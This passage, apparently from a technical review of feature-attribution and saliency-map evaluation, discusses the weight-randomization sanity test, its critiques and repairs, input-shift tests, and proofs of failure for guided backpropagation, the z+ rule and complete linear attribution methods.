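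Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps" something similar happens in deeper networks. They hadn't shown it, and the plain gradient, for which they derived the formula, does change in the deep networks they tested. Another reviewer pointed out that a network with one convolutional layer is more or less an edge detector followed by pooling (adding up over the picture). Edges might then be the correct explanation of this network, in which case a method that shows them hasn't failed.

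### What the failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail their tests are inadequate for tasks that depend on the model or the data, such as debugging a model, explaining the relationship it learned between inputs and outputs, and finding outliers in the data. They leave other uses open. Even a random network's architecture favours some patterns over others, and other researchers had used networks with random starting weights to remove noise from a picture without any further training data. A map that ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture, so people may use it where they believe knowing the architecture is enough. Few such tasks come to mind, and hardly anyone looks at a saliency map for that reason.

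Elsewhere they went further and called some widely used methods "independent" of both the training data and the weights. This slightly overstates their results for guided backpropagation, whose maps did change somewhat when the labels were shuffled. They also described the paper as a stepping stone towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued that the image tasks in the experiments confound even the narrower conclusion.

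### How others have used the test

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the tests to networks that find objects in a photograph and draw boxes around them. They tried guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both on three detectors, which they randomized step by step. They judged by eye, on 15 images, whether the maps changed in features such as texture and whether they still looked like edge drawings. On EfficientDet-D0, the newest detector, all four methods got the top score of 7. On SSD, an older one, all four got 5. On Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients got 5 and guided backpropagation got 1, with or without SmoothGrad. Guided backpropagation scored low partly because a checkerboard pattern stayed in its maps no matter how many weights were randomized.

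Guided backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that detector has no ReLUs, which is where the method drops negative signals. Without them, it is the same as the plain gradient. The failure that Adebayo and colleagues found therefore applies to guided backpropagation on ReLU networks, and an engineer with a different kind of network would have to run the test again. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude more broadly that explainability depends more on the detector than on the method, but 15 images and a subjective score are weak evidence for that. Their verdicts also conflict. They write that every method passes because the maps changed in some respect, and later that only EfficientDet-D0 gives maps that pass both the weight and the label test, although the label test they describe used only an SSD detector.

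The test has also become a routine check in papers that introduce new methods. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, proposed h-Shap, which repeatedly divides an image into quarters and continues only with the quarters that matter to the prediction. In an appendix, they randomized all the weights of a small network trained to detect whether an image contains a cross. The maps from h-Shap and every method they compared it with degraded, so all the methods passed. The test therefore did not distinguish between them, although h-Shap was clearly more accurate than the others when Teneggi and colleagues compared the trained network's maps with the true positions of the crosses.

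Researchers can also design a method to pass the test. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute gradient times input for every label. At each pixel, they keep a positive score for the chosen label only if no other label has a higher score, and a negative score only if no other label has a lower one. They set all other scores to zero. In a random network with 1,000 labels, each label is equally likely to have the highest or lowest score at a pixel, so hardly any of the chosen label's scores remain and the map is almost blank. Gupta and Arora saw nearly blank maps when they randomized any single layer of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier.

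In a trained network, the chosen label scores much higher than the others, often two to four times as high. The pixel scores add up roughly to the label's score, so the chosen label wins enough pixels to leave a recognisable map. A blank map is a sensible output for a network that has learned nothing. But the competition between labels would blank out a random network's map whether or not it keeps the right pixels in a trained one, so passing the test is weak evidence that it does. A NIPS reviewer saw the same limit in this test that Rumbelow sees in sanity checks generally, and had already predicted that optimizing for it wouldn't get the field much further.

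### Shifting the input instead of the weights

The randomization test checks that a map changes when the network does. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) had proposed an opposite check, called input invariance, which says that a map should stay the same when a change to the input doesn't affect the network's predictions.

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* describes a network trained on MNIST with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black is −1 and white is 0. The second network has the same weights, but each first-layer neuron's constant changes from *b* to *b* − *w*·*m*, where *w* is the neuron's weights and *m* is the shift. This cancels the shift exactly, so every prediction stays the same. For example, a neuron with weight 2 and constant 0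 gives 1 for an input of 0.5. After the shift, the input is −0.5, the constant is 2, and the neuron still gives 1. The gradient is 2 both times, but gradient times input goes from 1 to −1.

Gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros and passed with a baseline set to the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which gives a black image in both versions. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged.

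Kindermans and colleagues also tried shifts that differ from pixel to pixel. When they added a checkerboard to every image and adjusted the constants to match, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated-gradients maps, even with the black baseline, because a single lowest value can't match a shift that varies across the image. They could also make a map show a picture of their choice. Gradient times input on a shifted image is the gradient times (*x* + *m*), and setting this equal to a picture *s* gives *m* = *s*/gradient − *x*. With a hand-drawn cat for *s*, and the shift limited to 0.3 either way so that the digit stayed visible, the maps showed a cat as the reason for recognising a digit. Only PatternAttribution passed. Its reference point comes from how the inputs vary across the dataset, which a constant shift doesn't affect.

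Guided backpropagation passes the shift test but fails the randomization test. An edge detector would also pass the first version of the shift test, because subtracting 1 from every pixel doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels. So a method can pass the shift test even if its output depends little on the network.

Whether a failure counts against integrated gradients depends on what its baseline is for. The method divides the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score among the pixels. A baseline of zeros is a black image in the first MNIST network and a white one in the second. The two maps differ because they compare the digit with different images, and both can be right. If the user shifts the baseline along with the images, from x̄ to x̄ + *m*, then *x* − x̄ and all the gradients on the path between them stay the same, so the maps agree for every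 constant shift, including the checkerboard and the cat. Teneggi and colleagues use the average training image as h-Shap's baseline, and a pixel-by-pixel average shifts with the data in the same way.

Integrated gradients need not give the same map when the images are shifted but the baseline stays fixed. The user has to choose a baseline that means the same thing in both versions, and the experiment shows that a careless choice can badly distort the map. Kindermans and colleagues point out that anyone would notice a cat in a digit's map, but a similar distortion in an audio or language model might go unseen. Gradient times input has a worse problem because the user can't change its baseline. It always treats zero as the absence of something, which suits a black MNIST background, but one of the NIPS reviewers remarked that there is no good reason to treat black differently from grey or white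 in a photograph.

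## When the randomization test itself is at fault

Adebayo and colleagues inferred that a method ignores the network if its maps stay the same when the weights are randomized. Their critics agree that an explanation should depend on the network, but argue that two maps can look alike or different for reasons unrelated to whether the method depends on the network. If so, good methods can fail the test and bad ones can pass it.

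### When both networks should give the same map

The randomization test specifies only that the maps for the trained and the random network should differ, not what either map should look like. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the maps should not always differ. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit is right for the trained network. It may also be right for a random network, if that network forms a good representation of the image. The two maps would then match even if the method worked perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the same can happen on ImageNet, where a photograph often shows a single centred object.

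They put this in terms of a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. It has four variables: the task *T*, the image *X*, the network *M* (trained or random) and the saliency map *S*. Arrows run from *T* to *X* and *M*, because the task determines both the images and what the trained network learns. Arrows also run from *X* and *M* to *S*, because the map depends on the image and the network. The researcher wants the effect of *M* on *S*, but *M* and *S* are also connected through *T* and *X*. Yona and Greenfeld therefore compare the maps separately for each task and average the differences:

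Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here Mₜ is the network trained on task *t*, and M′ is the random one. Suppose the task is equally likely to be ordinary digit recognition or telling whole digits from digits with the bottom half deleted. Half the images in the deletion task are damaged, so any given whole digit appears there half as often as in ordinary recognition. The weights for a whole digit are therefore 2/3 for recognition and 1/3 for deletion. If the maps agree at some pixel on the recognition task and differ by 0.6 on the deletion task, Λ is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.2. The original test covers only ordinary tasks, so it would show no difference at that pixel.

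The formula adds the other tasks, so the argument depends on what happens there. From the graph, the formula seems to remove a statistical bias, but Adebayo and colleagues had already closed the connection through *X* by giving both networks the same image.

Yona and Greenfeld tried the plain gradient and guided backpropagation on custom tasks of this kind. They first trained a network to detect deleted halves. On ordinary digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. Next they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy. Both methods highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second. Finally, they joined two small ImageNet photographs into one image, one from five classes that determined the label, such as espresso,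 and the other from five classes that didn't matter, such as baboon. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 classifier on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. On an espresso–baboon pair, both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network, but they highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one pretrained on ImageNet but not fine-tuned on the pairs.

Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, but a few clear examples are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. These examples don't show that it is good for debugging, because in each task the relevant and irrelevant parts of the image are in different places, and a map only has to get the location right. Someone debugging a cat classifier may want to know whether it relies on the outline of the ears or the colour of the fur. Both are on the cat, and guided backpropagation might produce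 much the same map either way.

The experiments also make the test less useful for choosing between methods, because the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass the modified version. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that dependence on the model may be too weak a requirement to separate the existing methods, and suggest comparing methods task by task on purpose-built data.

### Signs and shared zeros

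The dispute over fair scoring began before the main paper appeared. In a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues reported that integrated-gradients maps on MNIST barely changed under randomization, with rank correlations close to 1. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result to two choices in the analysis. They had helped invent integrated gradients, so they had an interest in the outcome, but anyone could check their objections by redoing the comparison.

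One choice was to compare absolute values, which discards the signs. The other was to include pixels that match the baseline, which integrated gradients gives a score of zero whatever the network does. The baseline was black, as is nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image.

Suppose two ten-pixel maps are zero at the same eight pixels, and the other two pixels score 5 and 1 in one map and 1 and 5 in the other. The maps rank those two pixels in opposite order, but the rank correlation over all ten pixels is still about 0.98 because both maps rank the same eight pixels last. Sundararajan and Taly found that two random lists of positive numbers correlate at more than 0.8 once half their entries are zero in both.

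When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, then levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated lists of random numbers gives maps that correlate at 0.424 on average, so the remaining correlation doesn't mean that the method kept part of its explanation. When they put the black pixels back but kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

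Adebayo and colleagues took up these concerns in the main paper, which reports results with and without signs. Which version is fair depends on what the user looks at. Many saliency pictures leave out the signs, and those pictures stay much the same after randomization. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at pictures rather than numbers, and that careless pictures can lose information. They also say they haven't shown the methods to be trustworthy. So the failure counts against a common way of displaying integrated gradients. An engineer can fix the display by giving positive and negative scores different colours.

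### Photographs and sentences

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) asked whether the randomization test's results on photographs also hold for text. They computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input difference. On the Inception image classifier, the maps without this multiplication looked random from the third randomized layer onwards. Their SSIM to the original maps was almost half that of the maps with the multiplication.

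They then fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences as positive or negative. Here the scores changed a great deal under randomization, with or without the multiplication. Each token's score is the sum of the scores across its embedding, and the positive and negative scores largely cancel. The embedding also has no visible structure, like a bird's outline, that could survive in the map.

The failure on photographs is therefore weak evidence about text. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, which exaggerates the contrast. When they computed rank correlation for both, the correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero on the photographs too, as soon as the last layer was random. Their averages also cover only ten examples. They recommend that users compare maps with and without multiplying by the input, which takes little work and shows how much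 of a map is just the input.

### Why noise gets the best score

For corresponding patches A and B of two maps, with averages μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB (how far the two patches rise and fall together), SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. In the randomization test, A comes from the trained network and B from the randomized one, and a low SSIM counts in the method's favour. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that, as long as the covariance isn't negative, the expected absolute score is lowest when it is zero. Pure noise has zero covariance.

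For example, suppose both patches have the same average and a variance of 0.04, and C₂ is 0.0009. The fraction with the averages is then 1, so only the covariance matters.

| Patches before and after randomization | Covariance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.04 | 1 |
| Similar | 0.03 | about 0.75 |
| Unrelated noise | 0 | about 0.01 |

A method that ignores the network and returns fresh random numbers each time gets the best score on the randomization test. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the average squared difference between maps. Adebayo and colleagues were reassured that noise scored near zero, but noise passes the test because of those same scores.

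The gradients of deep ReLU networks vary almost like noise from pixel to pixel. Binder and colleagues normalized the maps so that the squared distance between unrelated ones should be about 2, and the distances for the plain gradient and integrated gradients were close to 2. The plain gradient's good result may reflect its noisiness as well as its dependence on the weights, and the randomization test can't separate the two.

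The noise problem weakens the passes and leaves the failures alone. Guided backpropagation's maps are smooth and hardly changed, and noise can't explain that.

### What random top layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues make a different argument about the failures, based on the order of randomization. Adebayo and colleagues randomized from the output downwards, so at most stages the lower layers were still trained. Write the network as *g*(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and *g* the randomized upper part. If φ doesn't respond to some pixel, *g* gets no information about that pixel, whatever the weights of *g* are. A faithful map must therefore score that pixel zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar. A method could score better on the test only by being less faithful.

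To see whether this happens, they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest using five different random seeds. They explained the results with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the layers, dividing it at each neuron among the inputs according to their contributions. After randomization, the lake surface in one photograph and the grass in another were still marked irrelevant, and the outlines of a fish and a golf ball were still visible. These uniform areas were already unimportant to the output of layer 12, so the pattern came largely from the part of the network that hadn't changed.

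Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron has random weights, and one group of its inputs is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size. If the strong group's weighted total is positive, the probability that the weak group's total exceeds it is at most about 3%, according to a formula derived by Binder and colleagues. The bound rises to 25% if there are a hundred weak inputs for every strong one. Binder and colleagues also estimated, using activations from three trained image networks, that such reversals are rare.

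ResNets keep even more of their original behaviour after randomization because skip connections copy activations past a layer and add them to its output. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34, its scores across all 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. The part of the map that came through the skip connection stayed practically the same, while the weaker part that came through the random layer changed a lot. A network that still behaves much as before should get much the same explanation, so the test's recorded answer, that the map should change, is wrong here.

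This argument accounts for much of the similarity at the intermediate stages, but not for everything Adebayo and colleagues saw. Their guided backpropagation maps still looked like the originals when every layer was random and no trained lower layers remained to preserve anything. A random convolutional network may favour edges, as the small one-filter example suggests, but Binder and colleagues' result is about trained lower layers and doesn't cover that case.

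They also doubt the test's relevance, because a network with random upper layers is unlike anything people deploy, and it isn't clear which practical property of a trained network the test measures. But debugging requires a map that depends on the weights, and even an unrealistic network can test for that, because its weights are known to be bad.

### Occlusion tests give a different ranking

A conflict between the randomization test and occlusion tests prompted Binder and colleagues' work. Occlusion tests cover the parts of an image that a map marks as most important and measure how far the network's confidence falls. Using ImageNet classifiers and 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient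 times input and integrated gradients. The randomization test had ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

The occlusion result is evidence that guided backpropagation finds regions that matter to the trained network, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Blurring patches still damages the image, and Binder and colleagues acknowledge that covering them differently would give different numbers. On photographs of single objects, a method could also find important regions by marking the sharpest edges, without using the network much. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs are a better check for this, since both photographs have edges and only one matters.

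### Two repairs

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to fix the test with two changes, which they had already introduced in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023).

Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test) is meant to reduce noise. It averages the maps for 50 copies of the image, each with slight random changes, before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. It also randomizes from the input upwards, so that no trained lower layers remain beneath random ones. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, smoothing made the gradient and SmoothGrad look considerably worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation, which supports Binder and colleagues' suspicion that noise had helped the gradient methods. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to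 0.46 on ResNet-18. Unless averaging leaves most of the noise in place, noise explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps altogether. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins and low when most fall into a few. The result is

(ξ(map for the fully random network) − ξ(map for the trained network)) / ξ(map for the trained network)

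If the trained network's scores are split evenly between two bins, the entropy is 1 bit. If the random network's scores are spread evenly over four bins, the entropy is 2 bits, and the result is (2 − 1)/1 = 1. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful method to give a positive result, reasoning that a random network's output is more disordered and its explanation should be less informative.

With this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. None of the ten methods was best on every network and dataset, and the margins were small. Random scores, which Hedström and colleagues included as a control, ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad still came out slightly below them.

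Like the old measure, the new one can fail a method for a sensible output. It never compares the two maps, so a method that moved every score to a different pixel would get exactly zero, as if nothing had changed. A method that returned a blank map for a random network, as Gupta and Arora's nearly does, would get −1, because a blank map has no entropy.

Hedström and colleagues checked the tests by making small and large changes to inputs and weights. A reliable test should give stable results after small changes and different ones after large changes, and a perfect test would score 1. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, one of the two repairs beat the original, though sometimes by as little as 0.001. Efficient MPRT scored between about 0.55 and 0.74, and the original between about 0.52 and 0.69. These scores measure consistency, and without a correct ranking to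 compare against, they don't show that the new ranking is closer to the truth.

### What remains of the verdict

Researchers still use the test, in both its old and its repaired forms. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity and cites Binder and colleagues and Hedström and colleagues in the same entry. Wang and colleagues repeat the original verdict that guided backpropagation is independent of the weights. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) uses Efficient MPRT to compare explanation methods on satellite and aerial images, and *REPEAT* (2024) applies it to estimates of how uncertain an explanation is. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests a new method with the original procedure, randomizing from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time. The rank correlations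 drop quickly, and the paper concludes that the method depends strongly on the model. Noise would also produce low correlations, so the conclusion needs support from a test that noise would fail.

The principle behind the original verdict still holds despite all the criticisms, and it still rules out an edge detector. Binder and colleagues accept this, and say the similarity score should be used only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization affects the map.

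Applied that way, the test rejects very little. Hedström and colleagues found that all ten of their methods changed at least somewhat, including guided backpropagation, so all ten pass. The original case against guided backpropagation depended on its maps changing less than the gradient's. That comparison isn't valid, because noise lowers similarity and a faithful map may legitimately stay similar. It is still troubling that guided backpropagation's maps changed so little when every layer was random, but a similarity score can't show whether those small changes contain the information needed to debug a network.

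## Failures established by mathematical proof

When a method fails in an experiment, an engineer has to find the cause before judging whether the method would also fail on the target network. A proof of failure makes this judgment easier because its assumptions are explicit, so the engineer can check whether the target network meets them. Some proofs cover all or nearly all networks that meet the assumptions. Others show only that the method fails on some of these networks, which may not include the target.

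### Guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed under randomization partly because of a programming error. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the NIPS reviewer's suspicion that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code kept the guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM maps identical for the early layers. But in Sixt and colleagues' own run, the guided backpropagation map still didn't change when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16.

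Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, prove that in a random network with enough filters, the guided backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image. The network has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a layer that adds up the results into class scores. All weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero.

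Let *y* be the patch of the image under the filters at one position, wᵢ the filters, and Vᵢ the weight that connects filter *i* at that position to the class score. Guided backpropagation gives the patch

Σᵢ max(Vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ · y > 0]

This is a weighted sum of the filters that responded to the patch, and those filters point roughly the same way as the patch. For example, if the patch is (3, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), only the first two respond. They add up to (2, 0), which is the patch on a different scale. A patch of (0, 3) gives (0, 2). The random class weights remove about half of the filters, but they do so independently of the patch, so with many filters the sum still points along it. Putting the patches back in their places redraws the image. The class makes no difference, because the positive parts of the *V*s have the same average for every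 class. The plain gradient also keeps the negative *V*s, so the filters cancel on average and leave noise.

The proof treats all patches as equally strong, so the copy is only approximate. The copy also relies on small filters. About a thousand 3 × 3 colour filters are enough to keep the error in the filter average below 0.1, but a fully connected network needs far more neurons for a good copy because each one takes the whole image as input. When Nie and colleagues tested this on a picture of a tabby cat, a random convolutional network with 64 filters gave a better copy than a fully connected one with 70,000 neurons.

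The theorem doesn't cover trained weights, for which Nie and colleagues give only an approximate argument. In a trained VGG-16, the weights leading into two different neurons of the first fully connected layer have very similar histograms. They infer that the two neurons send back nearly the same signal. But two neurons can have the same distribution of weights and assign those weights to the inputs quite differently.

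Their experiments are better evidence. They altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed. They also found that the trained convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as plain background, so the guided backpropagation map is only a partial copy of the image. This may be why the method does well on occlusion tests, since the later layers can use only the patches that remain. It would also fit Yona and Greenfeld's results with paired photographs if fine-tuning taught the convolutional layers to ignore the irrelevant photograph. An engineer could still use guided backpropagation to see what gets through the convolutional layers, but not to learn why the network chose one class over another.

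### Later layers fade from the map

Several other methods replace the gradient with their own rule for passing relevance backwards. A common one is the z⁺ rule, which divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If a neuron's inputs contribute 4, 1 and −2 to its total, they receive 80%, 20% and 0% of its relevance. Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one version of LRP use this rule.

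The shares for a whole layer form a matrix with one column for each output neuron and one row for each input. The saliency map is the product of all the layers' matrices, multiplied by a vector that selects the class. The matrices have no negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, in which every column is a multiple of the same column. With a rank-one matrix, the vector passed back from the later layers changes only the map's brightness.

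Suppose an image has two pixels and every layer of a network has the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6). The first column of the product of the layers' matrices is the map for "cat", and the second is the map for "dog". With two layers, the cat map is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.2) + 0.2 × (0.4, 0.6) = (0.72, 0.28).

| Layers | Map for "cat" | Map for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.60) |
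| 2 | (0.72, 0.28) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 3 | (0.69, 0.31) | (0.62, 0.38) |
| 5 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.66, 0.34) |

With one layer, the two classes depend mainly on different pixels, but with five layers their maps are almost identical. If we replace the last layer's matrix, which decides the class, with one that has rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1), the cat map changes only from (0.67, 0.33) to (0.65, 0.35).

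The proof uses the widest angle between the columns of the product. Each column of a new product is a mixture of the previous product's columns with no negative weights, so it lies between them. The widest angle therefore never grows, and under the theorem's conditions it shrinks to zero. Negative entries can prevent this shrinking. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has perpendicular columns, and they stay perpendicular however often we multiply the matrix by itself. The plain gradient allows negative entries, so it doesn't have this problem.

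The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is all zeros and no two columns are perpendicular. An engineer can check this for a given network. Fully connected layers meet the conditions, but convolutions with 1 × 1 filters don't, because they never mix different positions in the image. With these filters, the columns align only within each position. The later layers can still brighten or dim a region, but they can't change the detail inside it. Larger filters overlap, so they mix positions, though more slowly than fully connected layers.

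Real networks also have a limited number of layers, while the theorem is about an infinite product. Sixt and colleagues tested how quickly the columns align by multiplying random positive matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. The columns matched to within the computer's rounding error after seven multiplications. They then used the methods to send pairs of random vectors back from the final layer of trained networks. The two results reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for every modified rule except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP equivalent to gradient times input.

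DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT's maps also converged, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that they found the right cause.

Sixt and colleagues also compared z⁺ maps for two classes in one trained network, and the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly identical. Binder and colleagues' defence of similar maps applies only to networks with random upper layers, so it doesn't cover this result.

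The proof doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which drops negative signals at each layer, so its calculation is not a plain matrix product. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation that also covers guided backpropagation and makes milder assumptions. It is based on how closely the maps align with the input. Under this explanation, a map changes if new weights destroy the alignment.

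Some users may not need a map that reflects the later layers. Sixt and colleagues give the example of researchers who used z⁺ maps to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Small local features are enough to predict the disease, and a scan contains no competing evidence that the map could fail to separate from them. This defence holds only if the user already knows that the later layers add little.

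### Scores that can't tell rising from falling

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. In their paper, a method is complete if its scores add up to the network's output minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. Wang and colleagues list both among the common requirements, though they warn that these may not be enough to make an explanation useful. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties in most settings. SHAP switches the features from their baseline values to their actual ones in every possible order and averages each feature's effect on the output.

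Bilodeau and colleagues show that, under two assumptions, it is impossible to guarantee that a user can infer from a feature's score what the network would do if the feature changed a little. The first assumption is that some of the baseline lies outside the range of small changes the user cares about. The second, the richness assumption, is that the possible networks include every function that behaves in a given way within that range and is piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the richness assumption.

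Suppose the user must decide from the score alone whether the output rises or falls. Let *a* be the lowest probability of a correct answer across all networks whose output rises, and *b* the lowest across all networks whose output falls. By the theorem, *a* + *b* is at most 1. A coin toss reaches this limit with 0.5 and 0.5, as does always answering "rises", with 1 and 0.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature's value is 2 and the user cares about values from 1.5 to 2.5. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at the baseline. The four small networks below compute their output from the feature's value *t*.

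| Network | Output near 2 | Score, baseline 0 | Score, baseline 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(t − 1) | rises | 1 | 0.1 |
| ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(t − 1.5) | falls | 1 | −0.1 |
| ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) | stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(t − 1) | falls | 0 | −0.1 |

With a baseline of 0, the first three networks all score 1. A user who answers "rises" with probability *q* on seeing a score of 1 is right for the first network with probability *q* and for the second with probability 1 − *q*, which add up to 1. The second and fourth networks behave identically near 2 but have different scores. The proof for many features uses networks that are sums of one-feature functions like these, so by linearity each feature's score can be set separately. The plain gradients of the four networks at 2 are 1, −1, 0 and −1, all correct. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always works if the range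 is small enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common tasks. In recourse, someone wants to know which way to change a feature, for instance whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant. In spurious feature detection, someone wants to know whether the output depends on a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They also cite an analysis of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. That inference is unsafe because a feature can score 0 while the output falls, as in the fourth network.

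The theorem is about the worst case, so the scores may still be right for a real network. To see how common errors are, Bilodeau and colleagues studied the functions *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, the score has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost all of the datasets. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets but were also close to guessing on images, so the image results don't show a weakness specific to complete methods.

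An engineer can also avoid the first assumption by choosing a baseline inside the range of interest. In the last column of the table, a baseline of 1.9 gives every score the correct sign. But the score then measures the effect of a small change instead of comparing the input with a typical or blank one. The theorem also doesn't cover a less common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features with values that are likely given the others. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it but haven't proved one.

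The proof does not apply to other questions. A SHAP score correctly divides up the difference between this applicant's result and the average applicant's, if that is what the user wants to know. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) generalizes this reply, arguing that each known failure of such methods occurs when someone uses them to answer a question they weren't designed for. That defends the methods but not their use for recourse, where the failure meets the relevance condition.

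Running the network on many changed inputs solves the task, so the failure doesn't come from the task being impossible either. Suppose a watermark covers 10 pixels, and the network's output never changes faster than its input. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that if a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would detect this with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for small groups of features.

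More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose income and house value nearly always rise together, and two equally accurate loan models each rely mainly on a different one. A stable ranking, which is the same for both models, must either be unfaithful to one of them or be incomplete, leaving the two features unranked. A computer checked the proof, which guards against mistakes like the one Sixt found in Nie and colleagues' proof. But this check can't establish that a user needs all three properties. For example, someone debugging a single network doesn't need a ranking that stays the same when the network is retrained.

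## Images and texts with planted evidence

To measure how often an attribution method is right about a trained classifier, researchers plant evidence in the network's training data and check whether the method highlights it. Proofs about attribution methods show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often the methods are right.

The correct-answer condition is the hard one to meet here, because the researchers control the data, while the method's output is a claim about the network. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its images. The centre sees many more cancer cases, so the stamp predicts the disease. A network might rely on the stamp, or it might detect the tumours and ignore the stamp.

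| Part of the image | Says something about the label | The network uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, for a network that relies on it | Yes | Yes |
| Timestamp, for a network that looks only at the tumour | Yes | No |
| Background that the network uses to correct for the lighting | No | Yes |
| Blank margin | No | No |

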